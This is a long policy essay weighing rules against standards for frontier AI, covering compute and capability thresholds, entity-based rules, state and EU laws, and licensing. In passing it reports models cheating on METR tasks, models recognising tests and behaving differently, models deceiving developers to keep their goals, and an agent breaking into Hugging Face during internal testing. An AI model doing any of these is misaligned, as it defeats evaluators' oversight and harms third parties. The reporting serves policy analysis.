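In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) analyzed when a precise rule is worth its cost. He treated the difference between rules and standards as one of timing, since a standard gets its content only after people act. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. If a rule costs F more to write than a standard, and each decision costs s under the standard and r under the rule, the rule is cheaper overall when n(s − r) > F, where n is the number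 of decisions. For example, if F is $2 million, s is $5,000 and r is $1,000, the rule is cheaper after 500 decisions. Rules therefore suit frequent activities such as driving, where speed limits govern billions of journeys. Kaplow added that people are more likely to do what the law requires when they can find out what that is at little cost.

He also separated timing from detail. A rule can be as simple as "60 miles an hour" or can vary with the vehicle, the weather and the time of day. Critics who complain that rules catch too much or too little are often comparing a simple rule with a standard that a court would apply in detail. A more detailed rule might answer the complaint, though it would take more work to write and to read.

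Frontier AI looks like a poor case for precise rules on Kaplow's account, because only a handful of companies make decisions under the law and lawmakers would incur F, the cost of writing the rules, repeatedly as the technology changes. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that clear rules become a liability whenever technology changes rapidly, because the cost of writing them slows adaptation.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by examining nine safety practices, including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting a model's files from theft and preventing misuse. It recommends that governments start with broad requirements, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, while overseeing compliance closely and building their own expertise. Requirements should become more specific as good practice emerges. Some can already be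 specific, such as the list of facts that companies report about their models.

Schuett and colleagues say their argument assumes that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers know more about safety than regulators do but have weaker reasons to act on it. It also assumes that regulators can judge a company's precautions more easily than they can prescribe them, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. If these assumptions fail, they think more specific rules might be preferable. They also admit that companies' poor incentives could favour either approach, since a company might abuse a broad principle or comply with only the letter of a narrow rule.

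Postrel would approve of half of this proposal, because it lets the people with the knowledge decide how to make a system safe. But it also gives regulators considerable discretion, which was her objection to Philip Howard's plan. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in the developers' offices. The assumption that developers can bear uncertainty is true of companies worth billions, but much less true of a newcomer trying to prove them wrong. Nor does anything guarantee that broad requirements will become clear ones. Schuett and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles.

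Kaplow's distinction between giving a law its content before or after people act matters most when harm is irrecoverable. A court can decide what "reasonable care" required only if it still exists afterwards. For the worst dangers, someone therefore has to apply any standard before the act, so the choice is between a bright line and an official's judgment in advance. A bright line is better if the forbidden act is easy to recognise and has few legitimate uses.

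Any precise line gives people an incentive to look for gaps. In the online world Habitat, some players bought dolls for 75 tokens from a vending machine and sold them for 100 to a pawn machine in another region. They then did the same with crystal balls, which cost 18,000 tokens and sold for 30,000, and the money supply quintupled overnight. They had broken no rule, and told the designers they had got the money "fair and square". A company facing a numerical limit on its models would have the same incentive, and better legal help in finding the gaps.

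### Where the questions conflict

A rule that satisfies one question may do badly on another, most often when the rule must last. People can plan around a stable line, but it becomes outdated as the technology changes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, therefore calls for a regulator flexible enough to keep requirements from ossifying. Dickinson explains that in the United States, public comment, economic analysis and the risk of lawsuits make revising rules so slow that agencies avoid it, relying instead on guidance and informal enforcement that are less visible to the public. The procedures that give people an appeal therefore also help make the rules outdated. But if an agency can change a definition overnight, people can't plan five years ahead.

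Stewart Brand's account of buildings suggests a partial answer. The statute can name the harm and change slowly, while a lower layer specifies how to measure the harm and changes more often. But whoever controls the measurement can change what the statute forbids without amending it, so the question of who decides must also be answered for the lower layer.

Generality causes a different conflict, since a line broad enough to catch every dangerous case will also catch harmless ones. *Who Can Say No?* observes that a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through. In the earlier example of a thousand experiments, ten each carry a 10% chance of irrecoverable disaster and the rest are harmless. If a broad rule stops all ten and also 5% of the others, about 50, then five out of six of the experiments it stops would have hurt nobody. A narrower rule might stop only 25 harmless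 experiments but miss two of the dangerous ones, which would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 19% (1 − 0.9²). Most people would accept stopping 25 more harmless experiments to avoid that. If the harm were something an insurer could pay for, most people would probably prefer the narrower rule.

### Two rules from biology

The questions should give sensible answers when applied to rules whose history is already known. States that join the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. The 1976 guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, governed work with recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had themselves asked for a pause in some of these experiments in 1974, and met at Asilomar,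 California, in 1975 to agree on precautions. The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and forbade a few outright, such as cloning the genes for botulinum toxin.

| Question | Biological weapons ban | NIH guidelines of 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it name? | An act: making or keeping agents without a peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them | A method, joining DNA, with experiments graded by suspected danger |
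| Does it bind everyone alike? | Yes, every member state, and no state may keep an arsenal | No, only institutions with NIH money; companies complied by choice |
| Who decides, and with what appeal? | Member states, which can complain to the UN Security Council; national courts try individuals | The NIH director, on scientists' advice, with committees at each institution; no separate appeals body |
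| Is it predictable? | Largely, because the core text has not changed; defensive research is the hard case | At any given time, yes, but the NIH revised the levels repeatedly |
| Can critics and newcomers prove others wrong? | In medicine, yes; on whether a state is cheating, hardly | Yes, by testing the risks and publishing the results |
| Are different rules possible inside it? | Yes, for peaceful work; none may permit weapons | Yes, by institution and by city |

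The Biological Weapons Convention largely has the form of a framework rule, although its central clause is not a bright line. Medical researchers need to keep dangerous germs, so the treaty forbids only types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and somebody has to judge which those are. It covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production". That wording was written before anyone had spliced genes from different organisms, and it applied to spliced organisms without amendment. The treaty also binds all its members equally, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons.

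The treaty fails on enforcement. It has no inspectors, and the permanent members of the Security Council can veto any action against themselves. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a very large secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat until 1992. Postrel's principle about commitments includes enforceability, so a treaty can have the form of a framework rule and still work poorly as one.

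The NIH guidelines have nearly the opposite record. They regulated a method, so they did not cover anyone who bred a dangerous microbe by older means. They were conditions of funding, which makes them closer to a nested rule, like McDonald's requirements for its franchisees, than to a law. Yet the NIH corrected them quickly. One requirement set a result, that almost none of the bacteria could survive if they escaped, and Roy Curtiss's laboratory in Alabama bred a strain to meet it. NIH scientists tested whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus could infect mice, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most work in the standard laboratory strain. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard in 1976, consulted a panel of residents, and then passed a slightly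 stricter ordinance of its own.

Graded containment survives in the American Biosafety Levels, which Schuett and colleagues describe as a typical rule-based system, detailed enough to cover where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks. The guidelines had an easy test, however, because most of the experiments they restricted turned out to be harmless. Their history shows that a cautious rule can be loosened as evidence arrives, but it doesn't show much about how the same arrangement would have worked if the danger had been real and the dangerous experiments had been the most profitable.

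*Who Can Say No?* raises a broader doubt about such comparisons. Older safeguards dealt with risks that were slower, could be described in advance and were mostly reversible. Frontier AI differs in all these respects, and an AI system, unlike the bacteria in Curtiss's laboratory, may also understand an inspection and plan around it. The doubt is greatest for rules that depend on testing what a system can do.

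### Toner's sorting of AI policies

Helen Toner's 2025 essay appears to be the first detailed attempt to apply Postrel's five principles to AI. She finds stasis in Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance and in the long-standing assumption that the world would be safer with fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. She also finds it in efforts to prevent misuse by limiting access to dangerous technology, and in the 2023 push for licences to train frontier models. In August 2023 she helped run two workshops on how such licensing might work, which concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least at the time. She also criticises the habit of asking for a "theory of victory", because it fixes attention on a single end state.

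She puts transparency requirements and whistleblower protections on the other side, because they give people information to act on, help them make commitments and let critics see what companies are doing. She includes third-party audits because they support credible commitments and can work as nested frameworks. Open models let many people use, test and study the technology, although she wants some "precautionary friction" before anyone releases a frontier model openly. She also favours building technologies that defend against other technologies, but can't easily match that to Postrel's list. She says that this is where her essay is supposed to offer solutions and that she doesn't really have them.

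Most of her sorting holds up under the six questions. A policy of having one AI project clearly fails because it prescribes a market structure. A law against punishing whistleblowers passes because it prohibits an act, binds all employers and leaves disputes to ordinary courts. But two of her categories are too broad. "Transparency" covers both a duty to publish one's own safety policy, which leaves a company free to write a better one, and a duty to complete an agency's prescribed tests and report the scores. Limiting access to dangerous technology isn't always stasist, as the biological weapons ban shows. It depends on whether the limit covers weapons or specifies who may have microscopes. She also doesn't say who would apply her friction for open models.

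### Objections to the test

Dean Ball would probably distrust any such test. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moving and the Still* (2026), he describes imagining a walk through a living cell. His textbooks had led him to expect an orderly city, but he learned that a cell is crowded and stormy, with nothing in it fixed. He says this led to his "deep skepticism of fixed rules" and his dislike of imposing right angles "on a curvy world". His objection is strong against categories that lawmakers invent, such as "frontier model", and many AI bills depend on such categories. But Postrel argues from biology that life would be impossible if chemical processes were arbitrary, and the turmoil in Ball's cell depends on chemistry that stays the same. Ball's scepticism has much less force against a ban on making a plague, and he has made exceptions for parts of biosecurity.

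Dickinson objects that no new rule is needed. He thinks the general law of contract, property, tort and crime can already deal with AI, because "fraud is still fraud". He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, with examples from the printing press to comic books and video games. On his view, almost every statute about AI names a product and should fail the test at the start. He is right wherever the general law already reaches the harm in time. But his examples are mostly of speech and entertainment, where society survived its mistakes. Murder was already a crime everywhere in 1972, and governments still had good reason to ban stockpiles of anthrax before anyone used them. Dickinson allows for legal change that is "rare, modest, and general", and a narrow ban like that might meet his description.

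The questions test what kind of rule a law is, not whether it is good, so a foolish law against whistling outdoors could pass. A government may also be right to direct an outcome in an emergency, as when it buys vaccines from one manufacturer or closes a harbour. In such cases, the test shows only that the measure should end when the emergency does.

The hardest objection is that the distinction between an act and a method depends on the description. Training a large model is an act, and so is opening an office at home. Swapping the technology helps, but honest readers may still disagree when a method and a harm usually go together. Naming the method would amount to naming the harm if nearly everyone who used the method caused the harm, but the rule would mostly forbid harmless work if only one in a hundred did. The disagreement is then about how often the method causes the harm. The NIH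 discovered that it had overestimated this rate for recombinant DNA only because it kept allowing some of the experiments.

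## Judging compute and capability thresholds

A threshold determines whom a law covers, but the severity of the law depends on the duty attached to it, so the same threshold can appear in a mild law or a severe one. For example, a law might require lorries above a certain weight to stop at a weighing station, or it might ban them from a bridge. Both limits are equally precise, but if officials choose the wrong weight, the first law delays a driver by ten minutes, while the second may prevent the whole journey.

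Suppose a threshold covers 100 AI models, of which five are dangerous. If each model's developer must write a report that takes one employee two weeks, the reports on the 95 harmless models take less than four years of one person's work in total. If the law instead bans every model above the threshold, the public loses those 95 models. Reporting is a lighter burden partly because it does less, since reports alone do not stop the five dangerous models. A threshold of 10^25 operations appears both in a European law that requires testing and in an American bill to ban superintelligence, and a reader could reasonably accept it in one and reject it in the other.

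Legislators have mostly considered two kinds of threshold. A compute threshold covers a model if training it took more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A capability threshold covers a model if tests show that it can do a particular task, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen.

### The lines now in law

The European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the rule as it stood in July 2026, includes any model with "high impact capabilities", which officials assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations), so compute serves as a proxy for capability, which is the legal test.

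The compute threshold can misclassify models in either direction, and the act allows for both errors. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that companies may contest the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Companies must evaluate models in the systemic-risk class, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

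Three American states set a compute threshold ten times higher and add a revenue threshold. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations.

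New York's RAISE Act originally covered models above 10^26 operations whose computation also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Before that text took effect, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced it with California's two thresholds. Illinois copied them in SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* "materially identical" to those of the other two states.

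In all three states, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model that gives facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. New York and Illinois require these large developers to register and share the cost of running the scheme, and Illinois also requires yearly outside audits.

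These duties are mild for a company that the threshold covers by mistake. SB 53 even accepts a developer's ordinary documentation for a model if it contains the required facts. The EU's duties require much more work, so it matters more that its lower threshold covers the right models.

### Counting operations

Compute thresholds do well on most of the six questions. They apply to anyone who trains a large enough model, regardless of company or product. Developers plan how much computation to use before training, so they can usually tell in advance whether the law will cover a model. Officials compare the computation used with the threshold and don't have to judge intentions or the merits of the research.

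The amount of compute used to build a model is a poor measure of its danger. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more favourable to compute thresholds, but it concedes that better data and new designs can make a model more capable without more compute. It recommends compute only as an initial measure, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

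In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan examine the 10^26 compute threshold in SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill. They point out that no research had found models above it especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use proxies, but they think this one is getting worse.

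Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem before replying, and it beat other frontier models in mathematics and coding. People still disagree about whether the bill would have covered o1. It almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version that also beat many frontier models in those subjects. Such models do better when they have longer to think, so part of their ability comes from computation after training.

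Training compute is also harder to count than it looks. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, experts thought that about 99% of the computation went into teaching a model to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025, industry observers put the later stages of training at 10 to 20% and expected that share to grow. They ask whether a developer should count the computation it uses to generate artificial training data, or a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy. They also ask what happens if a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train a model below the threshold.

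The three state laws count computation used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material modifications. When a developer compresses a model into a smaller one, the Commission's guidelines look at the computation used for the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge, although that passage is about whether the smaller model is general-purpose. The state definitions do not mention artificial data or failed runs. A company close to the threshold has an incentive to choose whichever way of counting keeps it below, and outsiders would find it hard to object, since the public did not even know whether o1 had crossed 10^26.

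### How a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need C/g^t after t years. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years if efficiency triples each year, and about 4.6 × 10^22 if it improves sixfold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the improvement at about 400% a year. Taken literally, that is a factor of five, which gives 8 × 10^22 after three years.

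Even a capability that starts well above the line can soon fall below it. If an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, developers can reproduce it below the EU's line after about two years at the threefold rate, or about fifteen months at the sixfold rate. This estimate assumes that efficiency gains help every ability equally and that anyone can use them. Companies keep some of their methods secret, so a small group may take longer. But a law that relied on this secrecy to keep a capability above the line would depend on something legislatures don't control.

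Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite evidence that the compute used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of four to five each year over the past decade. To estimate how many models would cross each compute threshold if such trends continued, they projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that companies would use 30 to 40% of it to train models for release, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023.

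| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 103–306 | 165 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45–148 | 81 |

Kumar and Manning forecast that each year will add more models than the one before, but parts of the forecast are shaky. Its growth rate of 4.1 times a year is a weighted average of two different estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they call the weights subjective. Their data cover only notable models, so they probably undercount models far below the frontier. Some of the models counted may also fall outside the rules. For example, the EU and the United States would not regulate models available only in China, and some image generators may not count as general-purpose.

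Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives a newer, broadly similar forecast. It reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 now, and that unnamed analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those dates would give about 56 in 2028, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range.

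A single compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. In 2028 it may cover dozens of unremarkable models, while a model just below it can do what only the largest models could do a few years earlier. Raising or lowering the threshold eases one problem and worsens the other.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time therefore depends on the law's purpose. To track the frontier, where new abilities are likely to appear first, the threshold has to rise. Ball argues that such a law gives the state a preview of abilities that many more people will soon have. To prevent a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as models that can provide that help become cheaper to build. SB 53 targets the frontier. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may also pose catastrophic risk in the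 future, and that California may then need another law.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would suit an agency with a small staff. But a developer could not be sure before training whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on how much computation a rival used. An older model's successor could also escape the law because another developer had trained a bigger model, even if the successor was no safer than the older model.

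### Testing what a model can do

Capability thresholds target the harm much more directly than compute thresholds do. A threshold set at "can guide a novice through making a nerve agent" covers any model with that ability, whatever method its developer used, and exempts an enormous model that only translates novels. It also needs no adjustment when training becomes cheaper. But someone has to measure the capability, and the measurement has to be reliable enough to carry legal consequences.

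METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes one of the best-known measurements of AI capability. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring those attempts gave 71 hours.

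Suppose a legislature had set a threshold at 40 hours, an ordinary working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far below or far above it depending on how cheating was scored, so whoever wrote the scoring rules would in effect have decided whether the law applied. More careful arithmetic would not settle which score to use, because the scoring methods measure different things. An employer who wants a week's programming done should count cheating as failure, but a regulator worried about systems that get around their controls might see it as evidence of the ability that matters.

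Tests can also understate what a model can do. A model that solves a problem honestly has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability. The testers may not have found the right way to ask, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 said during some tests that it suspected it was being tested. Such a remark does not show that a model is hiding anything, but good behaviour in a test that a model can recognise is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A low score is therefore a poor basis for a legal exemption.

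Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a dangerous ability would probably appear while the developer is still training the model, when it is hardest to measure. They add that experts disagree about which properties are dangerous. Some experiments suggest that models may deceive their developers to avoid losing their original goals, but researchers dispute how well the results predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

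Incentives may be an even bigger problem. If a law covers only developers whose models are found to be dangerous, a developer can avoid the law by not testing for danger. Much of what the public knows about these risks comes from the companies' own tests, so such a trigger could reduce the evidence it depends on.

One remedy is to use two thresholds. A crude one, such as compute or spending, determines who must test, and the test results determine who must take stronger precautions. A company then can't avoid testing by staying ignorant of what its model can do. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way, since its compute presumption triggers a duty to evaluate. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to say how they define and assess their own capability thresholds, so companies can try different measurements and critics can compare them. Neither arrangement helps with a dangerous model below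 the crude threshold, because nobody has to test it.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have a law cover the large companies that develop frontier AI. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration, and that legislators could count spending on computation instead, or combine the two.

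They argue, in part, that models have become a poor unit for the law to regulate. A developer might run dozens of small models as one system, which could be more dangerous than a single large model above the regulatory threshold. A developer might also have a highly capable model without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with it, and the danger could come from using them together. Some risks do not come from a model's properties at all, such as a foreign government stealing a secret training method or an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems.

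They compare AI with banking and medicine. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Much financial law applies to the institution instead, because a sound financial product can turn dangerous overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Frontier AI is more like banking in this respect. Ball notes that companies alter their models almost every week, and a new attack can defeat safeguards that worked the day before.

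Company size is also easier for legislators to track, because the identity and budgets of the leading developers change more slowly than their methods. The law would therefore need fewer amendments. A high enough size threshold would spare start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on the few firms that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties might still concern particular models, but they argue that no one should have to settle how to count operations or define deception to find out whether the law applies to a company.

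But the sample wording is less precise than its dollar figure. It covers only research whose "express or foreseeable aim" is a model that can reason across many fields at a level comparable to typical human thought. Accountants would have to decide how much of a shared data centre's cost, or of a researcher's salary, to attribute to that aim. An outsider could hardly prove what a company plans to spend, even if the company itself knows. The sample also refers to a single person or entity, whereas the state laws count affiliates, so a business can less easily escape those laws by dividing itself into several companies.

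A more serious objection is that a company rule could miss many of the firms able to offer a capability once it becomes cheaper to develop. If the cost of a capability fell in step with the computation it needs, one that took $1 billion to develop would take about $37 million after three years at the threefold rate, and less than $5 million at the sixfold rate. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that they want the state to learn about new dangers early, and that other laws can deal with them once they have spread. That division of labour is reasonable only if the other laws exist, because a company threshold cannot by itself enforce a prohibition on helping people to make a plague.

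The states' revenue threshold indicates which companies can afford to comply, but research spending is a better guide to which are near the frontier. A new laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors and train one of the most capable models in the world before it had much revenue. The state laws would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer and would not require it to publish a plan for catastrophic risk. They would require a plan from a search company with one modest research project above 10^26 operations, because of its advertising revenue.

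### Whether exempting small firms favours a class

A law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue may violate Hayek's condition that restrictions affect all producers equally, depending on which requirements it exempts them from. For comparison, all vehicles must obey the speed limit but only heavy ones must stop at weighing stations, and few people think the weighing rule favours lighter vehicles.

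Exempting small firms from some paperwork can be fair, because equal duties fall hardest on the smallest firms, as Mississippi's age-checking law did on Bluesky. The California and New York laws also apply their heavier duties to any developer above the compute line whose revenue passes the threshold, so no official chooses which firms are covered. Smaller firms above the compute line still have to publish their model reports and report critical incidents.

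Exempting small companies from a prohibition is much harder to defend. If the law forbade only large companies to supply working instructions for a nerve agent, the instructions would be just as deadly coming from small ones, and customers could still get them. For harm of that size, the limit has to depend on the danger rather than the size of the company. This distinction also counts against the EU's treatment of compute as a sign of danger if small developers could contest the presumption only at great expense, because the right to an exception would then benefit large firms most.

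Some exceptions in New York's act are more doubtful. It does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research, or to the Empire AI consortium, a computing project the state helped create. The university exemption is at least tied to an activity, although an out-of-state university or a private research institute might do the same work without being exempt. The consortium is exempt by name. New York and Illinois also define "person" to exclude government bodies, so a state agency that trained a model above 10^26 operations would apparently owe the public none of the reports that a company owes. Its model would pose the same risk, so these exemptions look like favours.

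A law that covers only the largest firms can also unintentionally help them. Customers may take official supervision as a mark of quality, as many people do with banks, and a supervised firm has more chances to shape the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the opposite, because exempting small companies reduces the pressure towards concentration. Which effect is larger probably depends on how demanding the requirements are. A yearly filing gives an incumbent little prestige, but a close, permanent relationship with a regulator might give it more.

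### Who may move the line

The four laws balance a stable line against an up-to-date one in different ways.

| Law | What officials can change themselves | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The number itself, and the status of any single model | The Commission, by a delegated act |
| California SB 53 | Which federal incident-reporting rules count as equivalent | The legislature; yearly recommendations from 2027 |
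| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus implementing rules and extra reporting duties | The legislature; yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Which federal reporting rules count as equivalent | The legislature; yearly reports from 2029 |

A delegated act lets the Commission amend part of a law on its own initiative, though the European Parliament and the member states can object. This is formally the most flexible of the four arrangements, but the Commission has been slow to use it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who worries about catastrophic risk, also supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission had a review of the threshold on its list of priorities, according to LexisNexis'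 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

Two months later the Commission had still not promised a new threshold, although tens of models were about to cross the old one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the choice as a test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. In late July 2026 the official text still set the threshold at 10^25. The Commission's power to act quickly did not ensure that it would, and the delay left companies unable to predict which threshold would apply to the models they were training.

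The French and German request also shows why the power to raise the threshold needs guarding. Whoever holds it can decide which firms fall below the line, and governments will naturally ask for a number that suits their own firms. The Commission's power to designate individual models below the line carries a similar risk. It lets the Commission catch an efficient but dangerous model that the compute threshold would miss, but it also means a company cannot be sure that staying under 10^25 operations is enough. The act limits this discretion by listing criteria in an annex, so the quality of those criteria matters more than the threshold itself.

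California's procedure is slower but more open. Each year the state's Department of Technology must advise whether the definitions still identify the frontier. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are close to the criteria for a good framework rule, and compute does well on the first two and badly on the third. The department only recommends, so the legislature must vote before anyone's obligations change. This protects developers from sudden changes, but a legislature busy with other matters could leave an obsolete threshold in force for years.

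The New York office that runs the scheme cannot redefine a frontier developer, but it may consider further reporting and publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. A company could therefore face new obligations without crossing a new threshold. A developer planning five years ahead would learn more from the limits on that rulemaking power than from the 10^26 compute threshold.

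## Judging licences and powers to block a model

Once a law covers a model, officials need some power over it. People in AI debates often call any such power "licensing", but these powers differ in who has to prove something and when.

| Power | Who must prove what | When | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer supplies its name and some facts; nobody has to prove safety | Around the time it crosses a threshold | The developer carries on |
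| Approval to train | The developer must show that a model it has not built will be safe enough | Before training | The model never exists |
| Approval to release | The developer must show that a finished model is safe enough | After testing, before outsiders use it | The model stays in the laboratory |
| Court order against one model | The government must show a judge that this model is dangerous | Whenever the danger appears | The model stays available |

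Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it, so only the two kinds of approval are licences. The last column probably matters most in practice, because tests of frontier models often give unclear results. With the same experts and the same ambiguous scores, a model could stay off the market under one system and on it under another.

New York and Illinois already require large frontier developers to register. This is a light duty unless officials may refuse to register a company, in which case registration works as a licence.

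Some dangers arise before a model is released, so requiring approval for release comes too late to prevent them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test involving an unreleased model. A regulator who examined models only when companies sought approval to release them would have had no reason to look at this one yet.

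A court order can also come too late. The weights of a model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run it. The physicist Steven Koonin points out in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that people can copy weights in seconds and use them without outsiders being able to tell. A judge can make a company stop serving a model from its own computers, but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

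### The push for licences in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. Two months later Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, the best-known academic case for such a scheme. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of released models, and models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement that might include licences. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a law that would create an independent licensing body.

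By then participants in Toner's workshops had already judged licensing infeasible, and the senators' later bill was milder than their outline. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, nobody could release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have to submit to evaluation, which is much easier than proving that a model is safe.

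### What Washington has done and proposed since

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A secret test would be a bad legal boundary because developers couldn't plan around it, but it does little harm while participation is voluntary. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump had postponed signing the order less than two weeks earlier, hours before the ceremony.

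Under one clause of the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The clause doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, Anthropic halted access to two of its models, citing export-control restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The United States thus blocked two models without a licensing law for AI or any AI statute setting out what officials had to prove.

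Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Obernolte's office describes it as a national, risk-based framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Most of the bill concerns reports and audits, but it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain violent or criminal acts without human oversight, or escape from control.

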